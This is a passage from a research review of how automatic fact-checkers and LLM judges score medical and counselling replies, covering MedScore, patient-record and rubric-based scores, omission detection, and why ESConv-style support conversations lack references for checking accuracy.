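Yet Qwen3, the better search program, caught only a few more errors than MedCPT, 22 instead of 17, and most of the passages it found were still poor evidence. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 label 200 passages from each program. To pass, a passage had to concern the right subject and the right patients, come from a reliable source, support or contradict the claim, and not be cut off in the wrong place. Only 14.5% of Qwen3's passages and 2% of MedCPT's met all these criteria. Claude's labels agreed fairly well with a human check of 50 passages.

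Even a relevant passage may not settle the claim. In one example from the paper, the claim is that adults may take 400 mg of ibuprofen every six hours, but the passage gives a dose per kilogram of body weight. The judge has to assume a weight, convert the units and decide whether the passage applies to adults. Other claims need two passages, such as one linking age to weaker liver function and another linking weaker liver function to a lower dose.

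Searching the web did worse than searching the medical corpus, with 15 errors caught through Google and 13 through Google Scholar. The researchers found false statements even on the websites of respected hospitals. GPT-5.4 caught the same number of errors at its highest reasoning setting as at its lowest, although it used eight times as many reasoning tokens.

Mistral Small 3, the small open model that was MedScore's original judge, caught the most errors, 30 of the 86. Huang and colleagues attribute this largely to luck, because its written reasoning was fully sound for only 64% of claims, compared with 89% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 also made these assessments of the reasoning. Luck may be part of it, but Mistral also flagged more sentences, and about the same share of its flags were right. Someone choosing a judge to screen replies for a human reviewer might reasonably prefer it. However,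 there were only 86 errors, and Mistral caught just eight more than GPT-5.4.

Huang and colleagues conclude that the procedure has a fundamental limitation when applied to open medical answers. Their evidence is good for current tools, since they tried six judges, four search programs and several sources. The same system did much better on SciFact-Open, a test built from claims in scientific papers, with an F1 of 72.5%. Its corpus contained about four-fifths of the papers behind that test, so the system works reasonably well when a clear answer exists and the search can find it. "Fundamental" is a strong word for results from 86 sentences in two specialties, particularly when clinicians themselves disagreed so often. But if a team runs MedScore on mental-health answers today, it will probably miss most of the errors that a clinician would catch.

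### When a single claim is too small

Splitting can hide a false causal claim, as the Everest example showed. Iqbal, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) point out in *MedSNIP* that splitting also breaks up other kinds of medical judgement. A laboratory value means little without its normal range, and a diagnosis may depend on several findings that prove nothing individually.

Their unit is the *snippet*, a group of related clauses that the judge checks together. In the ankle reply, the X-ray advice and its condition would form one snippet, just as they form one claim in MedScore's list. But a snippet can be larger than a MedScore claim. If the reply had also explained that being unable to put weight on an ankle can be a sign of a broken bone, that explanation could be part of the same snippet.

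To build a test set, six annotators grouped 5,755 claims from 276 medical answers into 2,524 snippets. Physicians had already checked each claim. The guidelines require annotators to keep an isolated false claim separate from the true ones around it, because a judge might otherwise accept the whole group.

Across three datasets, checking snippets detected false statements at least as well as checking single claims. Among the kinds of clause that the annotators merged, chains of causes and conditions gained the most. Checking snippets also reduced calls to the judge by 24% to 73%, though using an expensive model for the grouping offsets some of that saving. The single claims followed FActScore's style, so MedScore's claims, which keep their conditions, might gain less from grouping.

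Iqbal and colleagues also had the annotators label whether each snippet was correct in general and whether it was correct for the particular patient. The two labels differed for 124 snippets (4.9%), including advice that is good for most people but wrong for the person who asked. For example, "Ibuprofen relieves the pain of a sprain" is true, and a medical corpus will support it, even if the user mentioned kidney disease two messages earlier. The annotators agreed less often on the patient-specific label than on the general one, so correctness for a particular patient is also harder for people to judge.

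### Missing warnings

The MedScore team acknowledges that the method, like FActScore, can't detect omissions. A better splitter, corpus or judge would not change this.

When the five clinicians rechecked the 225 sentences from MedExpert, they decided that 37 contained no false statement but left something out, almost half the number of confirmed factual errors. A high MedScore therefore can't establish that an answer is safe to follow, even if every verdict behind it is correct.

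## Medical scores that check against a record, a doctor's answer or a list of required points

To see what it would take to catch a missing warning, suppose someone writes, "I take lithium for bipolar disorder and I've hurt my back. Is ibuprofen OK?" In this invented example, a chatbot answers:

> Ibuprofen can ease back pain. It can irritate the stomach, so it is best taken with food. Most back pain gets better within a few weeks, and it helps to keep moving.

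MedScore might turn this reply into five claims. A medical library would support all of them, so the reply would score 100%. But ibuprofen can raise blood lithium to poisonous levels, and the reply doesn't mention lithium.

A library holds millions of true statements but doesn't show which ones belong in a particular reply. To find what the reply leaves out, a scorer needs something specific to the case. Researchers have built medical scores around the patient's record, a doctor's own answer, or a list of points that a good answer must include.

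### A patient's record

Hospitals increasingly use language models to summarise a patient's stay. A summary makes claims about one person, such as why doctors put her on a ventilator, and only her own notes can confirm them.

Before a scorer can use those notes as evidence, it usually has to split them, and they are full of abbreviations, fragments and lists. Munnangi, Swaminathan and colleagues (2024), in *FactEHR*, had four models split 2,168 notes from three hospital systems into claims. A good list of claims should match its note, so the researchers checked each list in both directions:

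fact precision = (claims in the list that the note supports) / (claims in the list)

fact recall = (sentences in the note that the list supports) / (sentences in the note)

On discharge summaries, GPT-4o had a precision of 97.0% but a recall of 79.0%. Nearly all its claims were correct, but they did not fully cover about a fifth of the sentences. GPT-4o was also the judge, which may have raised its score, though clinical experts agreed with 86% of a sample of the matches it accepted. The models also differed widely in how finely they split these summaries. OpenAI's o1-mini produced 1.55 claims per sentence and Llama 3 8B only 0.60. Experts read 20 of the lists and found only one that contained everything in the note.

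These gaps matter because a claim that the splitter leaves out never reaches the judge, so a mistake in it can't lower the score.

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) built a full checking system for hospital summaries and called it VeriFact. It has no connection with the VeriFact that repairs incomplete claims. The clinical system works as follows:

1. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, splits the summary into claims.
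2. The same model splits all the patient's other notes, and the system stores the results with the date, author and type of each note.
3. For each claim in the summary, a search program retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant statements from the record.
4. The model then judges the claim as supported, not supported (contradicted or only partly right) or not addressed.

According to one summary, doctors had intubated a man because his septic shock was getting worse. The retrieved nursing notes gave a procedure as the reason, so the judge marked the claim as not supported. The summary also included a claim that he had arrived vomiting, which the retrieved notes didn't mention, so the judge marked it as not addressed. The judge accepted 27 of the summary's 30 claims.

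To test VeriFact, 25 clinicians spent 1,618 hours labelling 13,290 statements about 100 patients, with three clinicians labelling each statement. PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) makes the labels available to approved researchers. On summaries written by a language model, VeriFact agreed with the final human label for 88.8% of claims and 92.7% of whole sentences. The clinicians agreed with one another on 88.5% of the claims and 84.7% of the sentences.

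Chung and colleagues take this as a sign that VeriFact checks facts better than the average clinician. But the comparison favours VeriFact, because its figures measure agreement with a majority vote, which reduces the effect of individual mistakes, while the clinicians' figures measure agreement between individuals. A single clinician would probably also agree with the majority more often than with a colleague.

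Most claims in these summaries were also correct, which makes high agreement easier to reach. On claims that at least one clinician had marked "not supported", the clinicians agreed only 34.0% of the time. Selecting claims this way is bound to lower agreement, but the result still suggests that people find it much harder to agree on errors than on correct statements.

VeriFact did worse on summaries that doctors had written. Even with the two negative verdicts combined, it agreed with the human label on only about 79% of claims. The doctors had also used outside records and bedside conversations, so many of their statements had no support in the available notes. VeriFact would also accept a summary that repeated a mistake in the record, and clinicians sometimes copy old mistakes from note to note.

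VeriFact can't detect omissions, which may be more common than hallucinations in hospital summaries. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 147 AI-written summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 hallucinations.

OmitEHR learns what belongs in a summary from clinicians' past summaries. Its model, trained on 5,000 hospital stays, predicts whether a clinician's summary would cover a given sentence from the notes. To check a new summary, the system takes the 100 highest-scoring sentences from the notes and has an LLM judge check which of them the summary covers. It flags the rest as possible omissions.

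Two clinicians reviewed the ten highest-ranked flags for each of 25 patients, without knowing which system had produced them. At least one clinician confirmed an average of 5.6 omissions per summary from OmitEHR, compared with 3.3 from a system in which a language model rated each sentence's importance. So past summaries seem to be a better guide to what matters than a model's ratings. But OmitEHR learns only what clinicians usually write down, so it would probably miss anything they habitually leave out.

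### A doctor's answer

A doctor's reply to the same patient is a stricter reference than a record because the doctor has decided what that patient needs to hear. Luo, Harandizadeh and colleagues (2026) used such replies in *From Generation to Collaboration* to test whether a language model could make a doctor's message warmer without changing its medical content.

They took 163 messages from men who had had surgery for prostate cancer, along with the doctors' replies, which were short and often blunt. Four models rewrote the replies to sound more empathetic. The researchers then compared each pair using a method they call the MedFactChecking score. It splits both versions into medical claims, ignoring sympathy and small talk, and calculates two figures:

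Fact-Recall = (claims in the doctor's reply that the edited reply supports) / (claims in the doctor's reply)

Fact-Precision = (claims in the edited reply that the doctor's reply supports) / (claims in the edited reply)

Low recall means that the edit lost information, and low precision means that it added some. For example, suppose a doctor writes, "You can start walking today. Don't lift anything over 5 kg for six weeks." The model changes this to:

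> I know how frustrating it is to be stuck indoors. You can start walking today, and a gentle swim will do you good. Go easy on lifting for a few weeks.

The doctor's reply makes two claims, and the edited reply fully preserves only the one about walking, so recall is 50%. The edited reply makes three claims, and the doctor's reply supports the ones about walking and lifting but not the one about swimming, so precision is 67%. The vague advice on lifting counts as supported because the doctor's strict limit implies it, so losing the limit lowers only recall. The opening sympathy affects neither figure.

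The doctors' 163 replies contained 934 claims in total.

| Editing model | Claims kept | Claims added | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 855 | 113 | 92% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 | 743 | 260 | 80% | 79% |
| Mistral 7B | 732 | 320 | 78% | 77% |
| Qwen3 14B | 744 | 355 | 80% | 75% |

Gemini did much better than the others, but it also did all the splitting into claims and the judging, so it may have favoured its own edits. Two machine-learning researchers checked the verdicts on Llama's edits and confirmed 139 of the 191 claims flagged as lost (73%) and 219 of the 262 flagged as added (84%). Many of the wrongly flagged claims had only been reworded.

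Two urologists also read Llama's edits without seeing the automatic results, and found possible inventions or medical errors in 32 of the 163. The most common problem, with 13 cases, was a recommendation for follow-up care that the doctor hadn't made. They also found seven unfounded medical assumptions and two cases of false reassurance. The automatic check caught 29 of the 32 problems.

That is less impressive than it sounds, because the check raised 453 flags in total, nearly three per reply, and a problem counted as caught if any flagged claim in the reply was of the same kind. Luo and colleagues don't say how many of the replies the urologists accepted also had flags. The test therefore shows that the score seldom misses a harmful change, but not that it can distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones.

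When the researchers asked Gemini for "extreme" empathy, precision fell from 91% to 78%, while recall stayed about the same. The model kept what the doctor had said but added more content of its own. All the models tended to add the most to the shortest replies.

After seeing the urologists' comments, the team wrote stricter instructions that forbade new advice, new follow-up suggestions and unfounded reassurance. With these instructions, Gemini reached 99% recall and 93% precision, although this test covered only the roughly 14 questions that a doctor could answer without the patient's record. LLM judges still rated the edited replies as more empathetic than the doctors' in over 90% of pairs. Researchers can therefore check the facts in a reply that a model has made warmer, as long as a doctor wrote the original.

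Without the original, the same score is hard to interpret. When Gemini answered those few questions from scratch, its recall was 39% and its precision 40%. Luo and colleagues call this a catastrophic failure of factual grounding, but accept that the answers may have been medically sound. Two good doctors might give different advice and so score badly against each other.

A reference written by a clinician can also be wrong. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections against transcripts of the consultations. All 98 had at least one discrepancy that mattered, most often a missing fact. MedFactChecking would penalise an edit that corrected a doctor's mistake and reward one that preserved it.

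### A list of required points

A list of required points gives a reply more freedom than a model answer does, since the reply can cover the points in any order and add others. An early medical example is K-QA, which Manes, Ronn and colleagues (2024) built from 1,212 questions that patients had asked on an online health service. Doctors answered 201 of them, and a second group of doctors split the answers into 1,589 points. They marked 892 as "must have", meaning a patient needs to hear them, and the rest as "nice to have". For a question about whether ringworm itches, three of the four points were must-haves.

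K-QA has two measures:

completeness = (must-have points that the reply states) / (must-have points)

hallucination rate = number of points on the full list that the reply contradicts

For the lithium question, a doctor might list three must-haves: ibuprofen can raise lithium to a dangerous level, the person should ask a doctor or pharmacist before taking it, and paracetamol is usually a safer choice. "Keeping active helps" might be a nice-to-have. The chatbot's reply includes none of the must-haves, so its completeness is 0%. Its hallucination rate is 0, a perfect score, because it contradicts nothing on the list.

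Manes and colleagues compare the hallucination rate to precision, but it covers much less. If the reply had said that ibuprofen cures bipolar disorder, the rate would still be 0, since no point on the list deals with that. An empty reply would also have a rate of 0. The measure works best when the doctors have foreseen the mistake. In one case, their list included the point that combining Buspar, an anxiety medicine, with Zoloft, a brand of sertraline, may increase the risk of serotonin syndrome, a dangerous reaction. A model's answer that the two had no known major interactions therefore counted as a contradiction.

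The K-QA results from January 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 with three worked examples in its prompt gave the most complete answers, which covered 67.7% of the must-haves. The doctors' work took about 450 hours and cost roughly $29,500, or nearly $150 per question.

Having a language model choose the must-have points can save money. *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2025) did this for questions that had no list of such points. GPT-4o's choices matched a medical student's on 80.9% of 293 points, with a kappa of 0.55. This is only moderate agreement, and it was measured against a single student.

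Later tests have larger lists than K-QA. For OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, according to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduces a similar test in Chinese. Some HealthBench criteria describe content that a reply should not contain. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) graded 3,474 of Google's AI Overviews against physician criteria of this kind, of which 28,962 described content to include and 12,218 described content to avoid.

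The lists of required points contain some errors. HealthBench Professional, a later version of HealthBench, has 525 cases based on clinicians' own queries (*InclusionMed*, 2026). *Position* (2026), a paper on medical AI and treatment outcomes, used a language model and some manual checks to compare the benchmark's criteria with clinical guidelines. The guidelines supported about 89% of the medical criteria but contradicted 28 criteria.

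Equal weighting is a problem here too. If the chatbot had recommended paracetamol and speaking to the pharmacist but left out the lithium interaction, its completeness would be 67%, the same as if it had left out the paracetamol. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a study in which clinicians weighted 184 criteria by importance. The models met 80% to 90% of the low-stakes criteria, but only 32.4% to 41.7% of those essential for safety. An unweighted average would hide much of that difference. Jiang and colleagues recommend capping the total score when a reply misses a critical point, so that minor points can't make up for it. The study covered only five deliberately difficult scenarios, so its percentages probably don't apply to everyday questions, but the argument for a cap doesn't depend on them.

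### Asking a judge what is missing

It would take much less work to skip the list and ask an LLM judge whether a reply leaves out anything important. DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, using three models and several sets of instructions. The replies came from HealthBench and from MedExpert, the collection on mental health and prenatal care that was also used to test MedScore.

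The judges did little better than chance. On MedExpert, the best AUROC was 0.56, where 0.5 is chance, and on HealthBench it was 0.66. To catch 90% of incomplete replies, clinicians would have had to read at least 90% of all replies. Worked examples and more detailed instructions made the judges flag more replies, but didn't make them better at telling complete replies from incomplete ones.

Even when a judge and the clinicians agreed that a reply was incomplete, they often identified different omissions. They named the same one in only 24.6% of these cases. Their concerns partly overlapped in another 45.2% and had nothing in common in 30.2%. For a reply about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician flagged a missing warning against weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge flagged a missing list of symptoms and conditions that would make exercise unsafe. A developer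 who revised the reply using the judge's comments would make it longer without adding the clinician's warning.

These percentages are somewhat uncertain. GPT-5 Mini, one of the three judges, also decided whether the reasons matched. The "clinician" verdicts for HealthBench came from GPT-4.1, which assessed each reply against criteria written by physicians. But the MedExpert verdicts came directly from clinicians, and the judges did even worse there. The judge's concerns about pregnancy were also reasonable, so some of the disagreement may be between two defensible views of what a patient needs to know.

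Fox and colleagues found a similar weakness in judges that check notes of medical consultations. They made 500 pairs of notes, each with one sound note and one that had a single error. The judges scored the flawed note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the error was an added or altered fact, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. The lead author works for a company that sells AI evaluation, but the result fits what DeLucia and colleagues found independently.

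A judge can't point to a missing fact in a note, so Fox and colleagues had a model first list the facts in the consultation transcript and then check the note for each one. The most sensitive version found only 36.9% of the notes with omissions and raised false alarms on 6.2% of the sound ones. But no judge without such a list could reliably tell a note with an omission from a complete one.

The method also needs a transcript that contains the missing fact. For the lithium question, a model could list what the user said and detect that the reply doesn't account for the lithium. But the warning about ibuprofen isn't in the conversation, so it would have to come from a doctor, a drug reference or the model's training.

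## Why counselling replies lack a reference to check against

A doctor can list the points that a safe answer about lithium and ibuprofen must include, but such a list is much harder to write for a reply to someone who says they can't keep up with a new job, because many different replies could help. No public source records what that person feels or has been through. Few support conversations have labels showing which statements are false, so it is also hard to test an automatic scorer. Solving one of these problems would not solve the others.

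### One recorded reply among many good ones

Much of the research on emotional support uses ESConv, a collection of English text conversations that Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems*. Lee, Yoo and colleagues (2026) reviewed 146 studies of AI for emotional support in *Before and After ChatGPT* and gave work based on ESConv its own category.

The ESConv team trained crowdworkers in basic support skills. Of the 5,449 people who applied to be supporters, 425 passed the training. Each supporter chatted with another crowdworker who brought a personal problem, such as a breakup or a lost job. Before writing a message, the supporter chose one of eight strategies, such as asking a question or reflecting the person's feelings. The team kept 1,053 conversations. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (2026) points out that these supporters were trained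 peers, not professional or crisis counsellors.

Researchers usually test a model on ESConv by cutting a conversation off just before one of the supporter's messages, having the model write the next message, and measuring how many words it shares with the recorded one. In one conversation, a person who hates their job is scared of not finding another. The recorded reply is "I can feel your pain just by chatting with you." A reply that asked what worried the person most about job hunting would share almost no words with this and score near zero, although it is at least as good.

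*How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System* (Liu, Lowe and colleagues, 2016) tested how well such scores match human opinion. It used 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 about technical problems with Ubuntu, a computer operating system. Volunteers rated how reasonable five possible replies to each conversation were, some from models and some from people. On Twitter, BLEU-2, which counts single words and word pairs, had a correlation of 0.36 with the ratings, and ROUGE had one of 0.12. On the technical conversations, no measure had a significant correlation. Inconsistent ratings don't explain these results, because the average ratings from two halves of the group had a correlation of about 0.95.

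Some of BLEU's modest success on Twitter came from words that carry little meaning. When the researchers removed punctuation and very common words, its correlation fell from 0.36 to 0.20. Measures that compare the meanings of words instead of their spelling did no better than BLEU-2. One of the paper's examples suggests why: a speaker proposes seeing a film, and the recorded answer is that the other person hates films and wants to do something active. A model's reply that eagerly agrees scores 0 on BLEU. Both answers are fine, but they mean opposite things, so the model's reply would also score poorly on a measure of meaning.

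That study was small and its models were primitive by today's standards, but later work on emotional support found similar problems. In the ESConv paper, one model wrote replies directly and another chose a strategy first. The second had a slightly lower BLEU-2 score, 5.35 against 5.45 on a scale of 0 to 100. Liu, Zheng and colleagues explain that a reply using a different strategy from the recorded one will also use very different words. But people who chatted with both models preferred the second in 51 conversations and the first in 34, a difference that was only weakly significant.

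Current models get very low overlap scores for replies that people like. In *ESC-Skills*, Zhu, Dou and colleagues (2026) gave several models written guides to emotional support techniques, which they call skills. They measured overlap on the ESConv test set with BLEU-4, the standard version of BLEU, and had three people rate 100 replies from each system.

| System | BLEU-4 (0 to 100) | Overall human rating (1 to 5) |
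|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 0.58 | 4.11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.62 | 3.47 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.68 | 4.21 |
| GPT-5.4 with skills | 0.70 | 4.31 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with skills | 0.83 | 3.91 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus with skills | 0.90 | 4.22 |

Qwen has the lowest BLEU-4 score in the table, but people rated it well above Claude Haiku 4.5, with or without skills. BLEU-4 and human ratings moved together when the researchers added skills to any one model, so overlap scores may detect an improvement in a model and still rank different models wrongly. They can also mislead within one model, since an early version of the skills slightly raised Qwen's scores on ROUGE and another overlap measure while the average emotional score of its simulated clients fell from 66.4 to 61.1.

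The recorded replies aren't especially good either. In *FiSMiness* (Zhao, Gu and colleagues, 2025), human raters gave them an average of 3.3 for satisfaction, compared with 3.5 for GPT-4o and 3.9 for the paper's own model. A system that copied every recorded reply would therefore get a perfect overlap score but a lower human rating than either model.

*FEEL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared six overlap scores with human rankings of seven support models. All six correlations were negative, from −0.03 to −0.33. With only seven models and ten conversation topics, the negative correlations could easily be due to chance, but the results give no reason to trust the scores.

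Researchers still report word-overlap scores. *PRCCF* (2026) and *EmoTrace* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) both use BLEU and ROUGE, though *EmoTrace* adds a helpfulness score and blind human comparisons. Overlap is easy to calculate and lets researchers compare a new model with old ones. But that comparison can be unreliable. *PRCCF* describes ESConv as having 1,300 conversations, while the three parts of it used in *EmoTrace* add up to 1,053, so the two papers may not have tested their models on the same replies.

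A scorer can work without the recorded reply. *Stop Training Against Soft Users* (2026) uses an automatic judge to estimate whether the client ends up feeling worse, the same or somewhat better, or has resolved the problem. In *Exploring Safety Alignment Evaluation of LLMs in Chinese Mental Health Dialogues*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) say gold-standard answers rarely exist for the messages they study, which are about suicide, self-harm and despair. Their judge answers five yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it shows empathy and whether it checks for danger. Mental-health professionals who answered the same questions agreed fairly well with one another (kappa = 0.70).

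These methods measure the quality of support, not accuracy. False reassurance can make a person feel better. A true statement can still be a poor reply. In *Muffin*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) give the example of a person who says they are upset and is told that sleeplessness can cause this. They count the reply as unhelpful because it offers information without empathy. To judge accuracy, a scorer still has to check a reply's claims against something.

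### What the client feels and what the client said

Suppose a client has told a chatbot that she started a new job last month and can't keep up with any of it. She drinks coffee in the evening to get the work done, and she misses her sister, who has moved to Canada. In this invented example, the chatbot replies:

> You're overwhelmed and ashamed of struggling. You only started this job last month, and your sister lives nearby. Coffee in the evening can keep people awake, and poor sleep can make anxiety worse.

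The reply contains six claims. The table shows what a checker could find in an encyclopedia and in the conversation itself.

| Claim | Encyclopedia | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| The client is overwhelmed | Nothing | Implied |
| The client is ashamed of struggling | Nothing | Nothing |
| The client started her job last month | Nothing | Supported |
| The client's sister lives nearby | Nothing | Contradicted |
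| Coffee in the evening can keep people awake | Supported | Nothing |
| Poor sleep can make anxiety worse | Supported | Nothing |

An encyclopedia supports two of the six claims, so the reply's factual precision is 33%. A team might reasonably object that no encyclopedia could contain the other four, and so exclude them, much as MedScore leaves out bedside manner. The reply would then score two out of two, or 100%.

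Neither score shows that the chatbot has misremembered where the sister lives. That mistake lowers the 33% score, but so does the correct statement about the job. If the chatbot had said that the sister lives in Canada, neither score would change. Yet of the six claims, the one about where the sister lives would probably upset the client most, because she has just said that she misses her sister.

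Chung, Dyer and Brocki (2023) argue in *Challenges of Large Language Models for Mental Health Counseling* that if a chatbot misstates a fact or belief the user has shared, the user loses trust in it, and the therapy depends on that trust. They draw on their experience of building such systems and don't measure how often this happens or how much harm it does.

They also distinguish two kinds of hallucination. An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the earlier conversation or an outside source. An *extrinsic* one is a claim that neither can confirm or refute. The claim about the sister is intrinsic because it contradicts what the client said. The claim about shame is extrinsic because she has said nothing about shame and no outside source could confirm or refute it.

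Only the claim about the sister is certainly wrong. The client may well be ashamed, and noticing an unspoken feeling is part of a supporter's job. Supporters often offer such a guess so that the other person can correct it. In one of the model messages in the ESConv training, the supporter suggests that the person feels ignored by everyone, then asks if that is right. If the client answers that she isn't ashamed, just tired, the wrong guess has still helped her explain herself. A scorer that treats every unsupported claim as a hallucination would penalise such guesses. The invented chatbot does deserve some criticism for overconfidence, because it stated its guess as a fact, but only the client can say whether the guess is false.

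Using the conversation as the knowledge source would catch the mistake about the sister, just as checking a hospital summary against the patient's notes can catch a mistake. But a transcript shows only what the client said. If she had written that her manager hated her, a reply that repeated this would be grounded in the transcript, but a checker still couldn't tell whether her manager did hate her.

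People also disagree about what a transcript shows. In *FECT* (Shin, Matharu and colleagues, 2025), annotators read customers' conversations with company contact centres and judged whether each one supported a claim that a language model had made about it. Without guidelines, two annotators had a kappa of only 0.28.

The researchers then wrote guidelines that split the task into steps. Annotators first looked for explicit mentions of the things named in the claim, such as a dental plan. Next, they looked for stated or implied evidence of any feelings or attitudes. Finally, they checked the relations between the parts, such as whether the customer had chosen the plan *because* it covered a certain dentist. With these guidelines, kappa rose to 0.58.

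The annotators could agree about a feeling when a particular message implied it. For example, they could agree that a customer was satisfied when the customer said "That's great news!" on hearing that a plan covered their doctor. They disagreed about the claim that another customer was frustrated. That customer had said they were concerned because their insurance card hadn't arrived. Some annotators thought that concern could lead to frustration, while others saw only concern. Rereading the conversation could not settle this because no message implied frustration.

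Shin and colleagues removed such cases, which comprised 31 claims about feelings and 53 about relations. That left 410 claims, and kappa reached 0.82. This makes sense for a benchmark, since a judge can't be scored on a claim without an agreed label. But the best LLM judge's F1 of 0.86 therefore applies only to claims on which people could agree. A counselling benchmark that followed the same rule would probably keep "overwhelmed", which the client's words imply, and drop "ashamed".

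Checking claims about a person's feelings could be easier or harder in counselling than in contact-centre calls. Clients talk about their feelings much more than customers do, so annotators would have more evidence, but supporters also make subtler claims about those feelings. Clients who say they're fine when they aren't would add a further difficulty, since a transcript records only what they said.

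### Where FActScore's assumptions fail

FActScore assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the texts in the source neither conflict nor overlap.

Whether people can agree that a claim is supported depends on the kind of claim. Careful readers would agree about the sister, the job and the coffee. They would probably agree that the client is overwhelmed, but the *FECT* results suggest that they might not agree about the shame. A biography has few claims like the one about shame, but reflecting feelings is one of the eight strategies that ESConv's supporters learned.

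Weighting all claims equally is as hard to defend in counselling as in medicine. The reply's mistake about the sister matters more than its general remark about sleep and anxiety, and a wrong number for a crisis line would matter even more.

The assumption that the reference source doesn't contradict itself fails partly because feelings change during a conversation, often because the counselling is meant to change them. ESConv's help-seekers rated the intensity of their distress from 1 to 5, and the average fell from 4.04 to 2.14 over conversations that lasted about 23 minutes on average. "You're very anxious" could therefore be true in the third message and false in the thirtieth. The transcript would contain evidence for both, and a scorer that retrieves the early message will accept an outdated claim. FActScore avoided this problem by checking facts such as dates of birth against a fixed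 copy of Wikipedia.

Public advice on mental health can also conflict, as the guidance on sprained ankles does. This problem is familiar in medicine, and a scorer can handle it by labelling the claim as disputed or using a source the team trusts. But the team can check a claim about the client's feelings only by asking the client.

### Few conversations have labels for factual errors

Even with the full transcript, a good medical library and sensible rules for claims about feelings, a team can't tell how often its scorer is wrong until people have checked some of the same claims by hand. The same FActScore judge could be almost exact for one system and far off for another, and researchers could see this only by comparing its results with freelancers' labels.

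ESConv labels the person's problem, their emotion and its intensity, the supporter's strategy, and how helpful the messages were, but not whether they were factually accurate. The team chose which conversations to keep based mainly on whether the person felt understood, whether the supporter stayed on topic, how long the messages were, and whether the person's distress had eased. A supporter who gave confident but false advice about antidepressants could meet all of these criteria.

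The strategy labels show where to look for factual errors, since they mark 904 supporter messages as "Information". One of these messages, from the training data, cites research to say that sleeping well before an exam helps students do better. The label doesn't record whether that claim is correct.

Later human ratings don't measure factual accuracy. For *FEEL*, six computer science students scored 200 conversations on six qualities. One of these, "informativeness", measures how well the supporter gets the other person to describe their problem. The ratings in *ESC-Skills* cover empathy, helpfulness and overall quality. Cai and colleagues come closer, since one of their five questions is whether the reply encourages the person to seek outside help and offers relevant resources. But a judge could answer yes without checking that a phone number in the reply is correct.

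Labelling the missing facts would take more than one kind of annotator. Any careful reader can compare a reply with the client's earlier messages. Checking claims about treatment takes a clinician, and even clinicians often disagree, as the recheck of MedExpert's labels showed. The client would have to check any claims about their own feelings.

ESConv shows that researchers can collect clients' judgements during a conversation. Its help-seekers rated helpfulness after every two new messages from the supporter. Researchers could have used the same method to ask them whether the supporter had understood their feelings correctly at that point. Adding such questions to conversations that have already taken place would be much harder.

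Real counselling also raises privacy problems that a study with paid volunteers largely avoids. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* uses ESConv as its public example of real support partly because crisis-line conversations are private. Chung, Dyer and Brocki want patients to give explicit consent before anyone uses their health records in a language model, and the same concern applies to sending transcripts to outside annotators. Some counselling data is now labelled for factual errors, so researchers can begin to test detectors.

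### Many claims are still ordinary facts

Despite these problems, counselling replies contain facts that can be checked, even when the reply is warm and personal. Examples include what a medicine does, what a diagnosis means, whether a treatment works and which number reaches a helpline. Chung, Dyer and Brocki say that suggestions for therapy and treatment must be checked against medical sources and known best practices.

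ESConv's strategy labels give a rough idea of how much of a conversation a public source could help check. The last column below is an interpretation of the strategies, not part of the dataset.

| Strategy | Share of supporter messages | Where evidence could come from |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 20.9% | Usually none needed |
| Other, such as greetings and thanks | 18.1% | Usually none needed |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1% | Mostly none available |
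| Providing suggestions | 15.6% | Sometimes a medical source |
| Self-disclosure | 9.4% | The supporter's own life |
| Reflection of feelings | 7.8% | The client |
| Information | 6.1% | A public source |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 5.9% | The conversation |

Information and suggestions together make up about 22% of the messages, but not all of these contain a checkable claim. "Could you try a few deep breaths?" is only a question, whereas "Deep breaths can help people calm down" is a claim that a medical source could confirm. Other strategies can also contain factual claims. For example, reassurance that panic attacks aren't dangerous is a medical claim, and a wrong one could matter a great deal.

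The share is probably higher for chatbots than for ESConv's supporters. Chung, Dyer and Brocki note that counselling has moved away from giving advice, while models such as GPT-4 often give very specific advice. This extra advice adds claims that could be wrong and need checking.

Self-disclosure by a human supporter, such as "I feel the same way!", may be true, but a chatbot that claims to have been through a divorce is making it up. A reader can reject that claim without looking anything up, but a word-overlap score would reward it if the human supporter in the recorded conversation had told a similar story.

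Some claims depend on both public facts and the client's personal history. It is easy to check that coffee in the evening can keep people awake, but "Coffee is the reason you can't sleep" also depends on the client, who might be awake because of a new job or worries about her sister. *FECT*'s annotators had the same difficulty deciding why a customer had chosen a plan. Advice about medicines often depends on both kinds of fact too, as in the lithium example.

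A suitable source doesn't guarantee a correct verdict. Even with a large medical library to search, the system tested on MedExpert missed most of the confirmed errors when it counted only refuted claims as errors. Better tools for searching and judging could reduce such failures, but they couldn't be used to determine from an encyclopedia whether a counselling client is ashamed.

A checker with both the transcript and a reliable health source could settle the invented reply's claims about the job, the sister, the coffee and the effect of poor sleep. It would catch the mistake about the sister, which neither encyclopedia score reflected. It could probably also accept that the client is overwhelmed, leaving only the claim about shame unsettled.

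## How well automatic detectors find errors in counselling replies

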